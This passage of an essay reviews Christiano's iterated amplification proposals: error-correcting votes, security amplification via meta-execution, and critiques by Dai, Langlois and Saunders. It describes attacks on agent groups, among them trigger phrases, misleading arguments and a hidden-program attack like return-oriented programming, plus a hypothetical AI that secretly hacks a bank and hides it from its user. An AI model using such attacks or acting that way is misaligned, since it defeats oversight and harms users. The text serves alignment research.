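Voting can work very well on long tasks with one right answer at each step. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving a stack of disks between three pegs. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned one move and the new position. The system repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If each reply is wrong one time in a thousand and the errors are independent, this rule leaves about one wrong move in a billion. The system finished the puzzle without an error. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per step.

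To make errors more independent, the system threw away replies that were too long or wrongly formatted, since these often came from confused reasoning. With a looser filter, the first two replies were both wrong on many more than the one or two moves expected if errors were independent. One move still took 18 rounds of voting. In an earlier check, 10,000 sampled moves were each run twice, and no move went wrong both times. But at an error rate of one in a thousand, each run would contain only about ten errors, so the check could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

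On less mechanical tasks, copies of one model mostly repeat each other's mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, and those of two different models 0.591. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, gives a formula for what correlated votes are worth:

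effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of votes and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. When ρ is 0.906, thirty answers are equivalent to 1.10 independent ones, and Christiano's three would be equivalent to 1.07. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), models voted on behalf of people. Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99 per cent of voters, and five runs were no more accurate than one for the worst-represented group.

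Using different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions.

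A commenter on the 2018 prize suggested having the agents solve a problem in several ways and treating disagreement as a warning. *Model Capability Dominates* reports trying something similar, giving each voter a different reasoning strategy, and concludes that this does not work.

Christiano's definition puts failures caused by the input under security amplification, so these results don't refute his scheme. They do suggest that the input causes most errors in current models, and that voting would therefore correct few of them. None of these studies measured the failure the scheme is meant to prevent, an agent occasionally turning against its user at random. Such failures could be far less correlated across copies than ordinary mistakes, or perfectly correlated if they came from a bad training run.

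The Hanoi task also differs greatly from the decisions Christiano had in mind. Each move had one right answer, so the system could count exact matches, and no agent had to judge another's proposal. People also supplied the strategy, and Meyerson and colleagues left steps that require new ideas to future work. *Voting Protocols as Coordination Mechanisms for Role-Constrained Multi-Agent Tutoring Systems* (2026) describes a procedure much closer to Christiano's, in which agents choose how to reply to a student. They propose replies, criticise the proposals without knowing who wrote them, revise their own and vote. This shows how a vote can work when many replies are acceptable, but Christiano's version also has to work when one of the three agents is trying to mislead the others.

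## Security amplification: making harmful inputs harder to find

Voting doesn't help when one input makes every copy fail, so Christiano treated such inputs as a separate problem. He measured a policy's security by how hard it is to find an input on which the policy behaves badly. This is more useful than measuring the share of inputs that are bad, because if one input in a trillion makes an agent fail, ordinary users will probably never encounter it, but a search for whatever the agent approves of may find it.

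Human judgment has many weak spots of this kind. People can be tricked or threatened, for example, and the software that collects their ratings can have faults. An AI that learns to imitate people or win their approval inherits these weak spots. Christiano wanted to start with a person and train a new agent in each round, removing some of the weak spots every time. The agents wouldn't have to become more capable. If this worked, developers could let a weak but well-behaved agent score the results of a huge search, with less risk that the search would find something terrible that the agent scored highly.

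Each round has to multiply the difficulty of an attack. Suppose an attacker needs an hour to break the first agent. If every round doubles that time, breaking the agent after 20 rounds takes about 120 years, compared with 21 hours if every round adds an hour. Difficulty has no single scale, so Christiano asked only that some reasonable measure of it multiply with each round.

The first agent also has to be fairly secure. Christiano thought people are secure enough, since other people can't reliably exploit them. But the method removes only the weaknesses that came from people. Training can add new ones, and developers would have to deal with those separately.

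### Three ways to attack an agent

Meta-execution might make attacks harder because no copy reads the attacker's whole input. Each copy reads either a small fragment of it or messages from other copies, which try not to write anything harmful. An attacker therefore needs an input that still does damage after cooperative agents have taken it apart and rephrased it. Christiano worked through three kinds of attack to explain why such inputs might be harder to find, but he didn't prove that they are.

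Suppose an agent fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". In meta-execution, one copy of the agent receives a pointer to a sentence containing the phrase, stored as a list of characters, and has the list divided into words. Separate copies each look at one word and answer questions about it. Other copies use pointers to build up the sentence's meaning, representing it as a claim that some person lacks the property of doing some activity. The group can work out what the sentence means without any copy reading the phrase.

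A copy might still write the phrase by accident while discussing that meaning. The group can't just ban the phrase, because the defence has to work against attackers who know of weaknesses the group hasn't discovered. Christiano proposed having the copies vary their wording at random, so that an attacker can't force any particular unusual phrase to appear.

Voting could then guard against the phrase occasionally appearing by accident. If each message has one chance in 10,000 of containing the phrase, a computation of 1,000 messages has a 9.5 per cent chance of containing it. Taking a majority vote of three independent computations reduces the chance of failure to 2.5 per cent. None of this works for a phrase as common as "one more", and Christiano thought an agent with that weakness was too insecure to start from.

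Splitting up words doesn't protect against an argument that persuades people when it shouldn't, because the group eventually has to judge the argument. Christiano suggested judging it more abstractly. The copies would decide how to check whether the claim behind one pointer follows from the claims behind two others, instead of reading a whole argument and consulting their intuition. He considered an evaluation faulty if the person would no longer think the argument should have persuaded them once they fully understood how the evaluation went.

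If the group still accepts a bad argument, one of the steps may be wrong, and another round of amplification can split that step further. Or the group may be wrong that the steps together should have been convincing. So there could be a fixed point, which is an argument that convinces the group and whose evaluation also looks convincing on review, as does the review of that evaluation, and so on without end. If such an argument exists, no number of rounds can make an attack harder than finding it.

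Christiano found it hard to think of a plausible example, and he wasn't sure that an argument with this property would be unreasonable. Conspiracy theories seem to come fairly close, though. Someone who accepts that missing evidence proves a cover-up will approve of each step that uses this rule, and will approve again when reviewing them. Christiano's bigger worry was that people wouldn't be able to evaluate arguments in this abstract way.

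His last case is an intuition that nobody can break down. For instance, a person may have an immediate reaction to a thought experiment about torture and simulations but be unable to explain it. An attacker could make a decision depend on that reaction. The group can still vary the details of the question, look for reasons to distrust the reaction, compare it with reactions to similar questions, and treat it as only one piece of evidence.

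If the reaction persisted through all these checks, Christiano no longer saw clear grounds for calling it a vulnerability. He had reached much the same conclusion about the persuasive argument. This is a weak point in his defence, because a consistent human bias could pass every check and still be wrong.

Christiano thought people could test some of these claims by acting as the copies themselves. Researchers could pick a simple idea and see whether a group can make decisions without any member encountering it, even when someone chooses inputs to try to expose them to it. His experiments with meta-execution, in a programming project called dwimmer, had made him more optimistic. But he expected that even if meta-execution worked, it would be hard to tell whether it improved security.

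### Simple questions as safe questions

By April 2018, Christiano had a more mathematical argument. Suppose every question has some level of complexity, and the group can split any question into simpler ones until it reaches questions too simple to split. If the simplest attack on a person is more complex than these simplest questions, the group can break every attack into harmless pieces. Attacking the group then takes a more complex question than attacking one person, and a group built out of groups is harder still to attack.

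To define complexity, Christiano imagined someone asking him to name a question at random. He might type random characters, or think of something that had happened to him and ask about that. Half the time, he would pick a random question, imagine answering it, and name one of the subquestions that came up. If µ(Q) is the probability that he ends up naming question Q, its complexity is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

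With logarithms to base 2, a question that comes up once in 1,024 tries has a complexity of 10 bits. Each halving of the probability adds one bit.

A subquestion is simpler than its parent if it is more likely to come up. Many different questions can lead to the same subquestion. Someone might ask when an event happened in order to find out whether it caused the Great Depression, or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. If Q₁, Q₂ and so on are all the parents that lead to the subquestion Q′, and each parent has N subquestions, then

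µ(Q′) > Σµ(Qᵢ) / 2N

The bound divides the parents' total probability by 2 because Christiano names a subquestion only half the time, and by N because he then has to pick the right one. With N = 16, it divides by 32. If there are 64 equally likely parents, the subquestion is more than twice as likely as any one of them, so it is at least one bit simpler. If there are only 8, the bound guarantees the subquestion only a quarter of a parent's probability, so it could be more complex than its parent.

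Splitting therefore helps when a subquestion leaves out enough information about its parent (roughly 5 bits when N is 16). A subquestion that repeats an attacker's strange sentence word for word may have only one possible parent, and then the bound gives no protection.

The bound follows from the definition of µ, but the claim that simple questions are safe is a guess that people would have to test. For a thoughtful person who knows about the likely attacks, Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions would contain no attack, and fairly unsafe assuming it for 10³⁰. He didn't know where between those numbers attacks would start to appear.

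He estimated that one person could generate about 200,000 questions a year, so ten people would need 50 years to generate 10⁸. But he expected people who were trying to find attacks to find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, which would make the search feasible. Finding no attacks would still leave some doubt, since 10⁸ random draws have a 37 per cent chance of missing a question that comes up once in 10⁸.

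Christiano was sure that this was not the right definition of complexity and expected a better one to turn up. He thought a better definition would need a way of splitting questions that connects any small set of them to many questions outside the set. The argument is an outline of a proof with several steps missing, and it also assumes that a group of corrigible agents is itself corrigible, which Yudkowsky disputed in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*.

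### What gets lost in small pieces

In gaining this security, the group would lose any skill that works only on a whole input. Wei Dai's example was translating a French sentence, which a person can do without being able to explain how. If nobody reads the whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough rounds the system may retain no knowledge of French and have to rely on a dictionary.

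Christiano accepted this loss and proposed to keep splitting tasks, using what he called an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to the billion or so most common questions. He hoped this overseer would still be universal, meaning that enough copies answering enough simple questions could produce arbitrarily capable reasoning. The group could then relearn French from books or translators, though it would have to weigh the benefit of each outside source against the risk of being attacked through it.

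If it is possible at all for people to reason without limit, a universal set of questions exists, because all the questions a person could ask in a lifetime would form one. The hard part is finding a set small enough to check for attacks. Christiano thought that if amplification worked well, there was about a 50 per cent chance it would use a set of reasoning steps that researchers understood, and otherwise it would use a messier set learned from people.

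Christiano had some informal evidence that dividing a task into small pieces can replace a skill nobody can explain. In a game he played three times, two debaters argued about what was in a picture that the judge couldn't see. One might say that it showed a cat because it had pointed ears, then defend this by describing the lines that formed an ear. If they eventually disagreed about a single pixel, the judge could look at that pixel. Christiano thought the honest debater could win quite easily, so a group could probably recognise a cat without any member seeing the picture. But a picture stays the same however people divide it up, while the meaning of a sentence often depends on who is speaking and why.

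Dai extended the translation problem in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018). To split a request well, a person has to understand what the user means and know how to help while leaving the user in control. Much of this knowledge may be as hard to explain as a translator's. If so, an overseer who sees only fragments would take requests too literally and miss ambiguities.

Dai argued that learning these skills from other people later doesn't solve the problem. Showing those people large pieces of a situation may corrupt them, so that the system learns from their corrupted judgment, while showing them small pieces loses the same knowledge again. Dai also asked why the system should use human overseers who only carry out simple mechanical steps, when programmers could write those steps as an ordinary algorithm. Christiano answered that people can do much more with a small input than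 any hand-written rule can, and that repeated training could make a very slow algorithm fast enough to use.

Much of the disagreement was about what counts as incorrigible. Dai imagined an AI that is asked to make some money and secretly hacks a bank because it doesn't know the user would object. Christiano called this a failure of competence, and said the AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hack because it knew the user would otherwise stop it. He thought an agent could reliably avoid such deliberate deception without understanding people very well, and that mistakes like the bank hack would be avoidable and not serious enough to stop the agent from improving.

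William Saunders, another participant, thought the AI in the bank example had made a rough model of the user's morals and then pushed it too far, which a corrigible agent should know not to do. Christiano had warned against a similar mistake. If a group first asks what the user wants and then asks which action is best according to those values, it may pursue its own mistaken guess as if it were the user's goal. He suggested asking what to do given that the group's view of the user's values is only a best guess, so that it has a reason to check with the user. But he admitted that he didn't know exactly what an overseer should do to stay corrigible.

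Christiano's distinction resolves part of Dai's objection, since an agent can be honest about its intentions and still misunderstand a request. It doesn't settle how much an agent must understand about people to recognise that it is deceiving them or taking away their control. Dai later acknowledged using "corrigible" differently from Christiano, and Christiano called the objection reasonable but not decisive.

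### A program hidden in the input

Christiano gave Dai $5,000, half of the money in *Prize for probable problems*, for this post and the discussion around it. He gave another $3,000 to Eric Langlois, who argued that an attacker could take over the whole group without corrupting any of its members.

Langlois started from the fact that meta-execution can run any computer program. This doesn't mean that every group would run a program hidden in its input, but Langlois noted that software systems often gain this ability by accident, and suspected that any group flexible enough to answer general questions would have it too. An attacker could then write an input that the group processes as a program. Each copy would carry out a harmless step, but together they would produce whatever the attacker wants.

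Langlois compared this to return-oriented programming, an attack in which the attacker adds no code but makes the computer run short pieces of its existing code in a new order. Every piece is legitimate, and the harm comes from the order. This is a serious problem for Christiano's complexity argument, which shows at best that each piece is safe to read.

Saunders added that small pieces might make such an attack harder to notice, because no copy can see that the whole input looks suspicious. The group may therefore become less secure overall even if each member becomes more secure. Langlois didn't show that these inputs would be easy to find, and a group that can run a program doesn't have to act on the result. Christiano described the argument as an intuition for why the problem may be harder than it looks, which seems about right.

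### How much the overseer should see

Saunders received the remaining $2,000 for pointing out that people were discussing two different versions of Christiano's approach. In one, a high-bandwidth overseer can read the whole input and has between 15 minutes and a day to process it. In the other, a low-bandwidth overseer sees only small pieces from a limited set. With a 10,000-word vocabulary, Christiano's range of 10⁸ to 10³⁰ possible inputs corresponds to phrases of about two to seven words.

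With a set this small, developers could in principle record the person's answer to every possible input and replace the person with a table. Any reason to doubt that many lookups in such a table could accomplish a task is therefore also a reason to doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could. Before building the system, researchers would have to find ways to split tasks into these tiny pieces, work out what corrigibility requires, and understand how people make progress in philosophy well enough to write the method down. Saunders thought the result would be more like people working out explicit rules of reasoning for an AI to learn than like an AI learning to reason from people.

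The high-bandwidth version avoids much of this work because a person can use common sense. But an attack that corrupts one copy could spread to others, and using more copies gives an attack more chances to start. Christiano thought special training might make the final agent safe even if its overseer was vulnerable.

Saunders warned that people might find the approach plausible because the high-bandwidth version is easy to picture, and then grow more confident in it because Christiano was confident, even though his confidence was mainly about the low-bandwidth version. Saunders became more nervous about the whole plan after separating the two, but still thought the high-bandwidth version might be useful for research or as a temporary measure.

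Christiano later wrote in a note added to his original post on security amplification that he still considered the basic approach plausible, but that it was now clear that meta-execution "on its own can't work". He didn't give a reason in the note. In the discussion of the prize, he mentioned that an earlier critic's comment had made him lower his goals for security amplification, though he thought a slightly different form of the scheme survived. He didn't connect that comment to the note.

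In a later discussion, one researcher thought the low-bandwidth version was unlikely to be competitive with ordinary AI and preferred to look for another way to handle strange inputs. The other participant recalled that Christiano had been about evenly split between the two versions.

Interest in the idea faded. A reader of the republished post searched the forum LessWrong for "security amplification" and "meta-execution" and found one passing mention in the previous three years. In November 2025, Dai published *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, a list of problems in AI risk that Dai had tried to make clearer to others. When a commenter asked whether anyone had made progress on them, Dai replied that Christiano had acknowledged some of the problems with iterated amplification and attempted solutions, but that Dai was not convinced the solutions worked.
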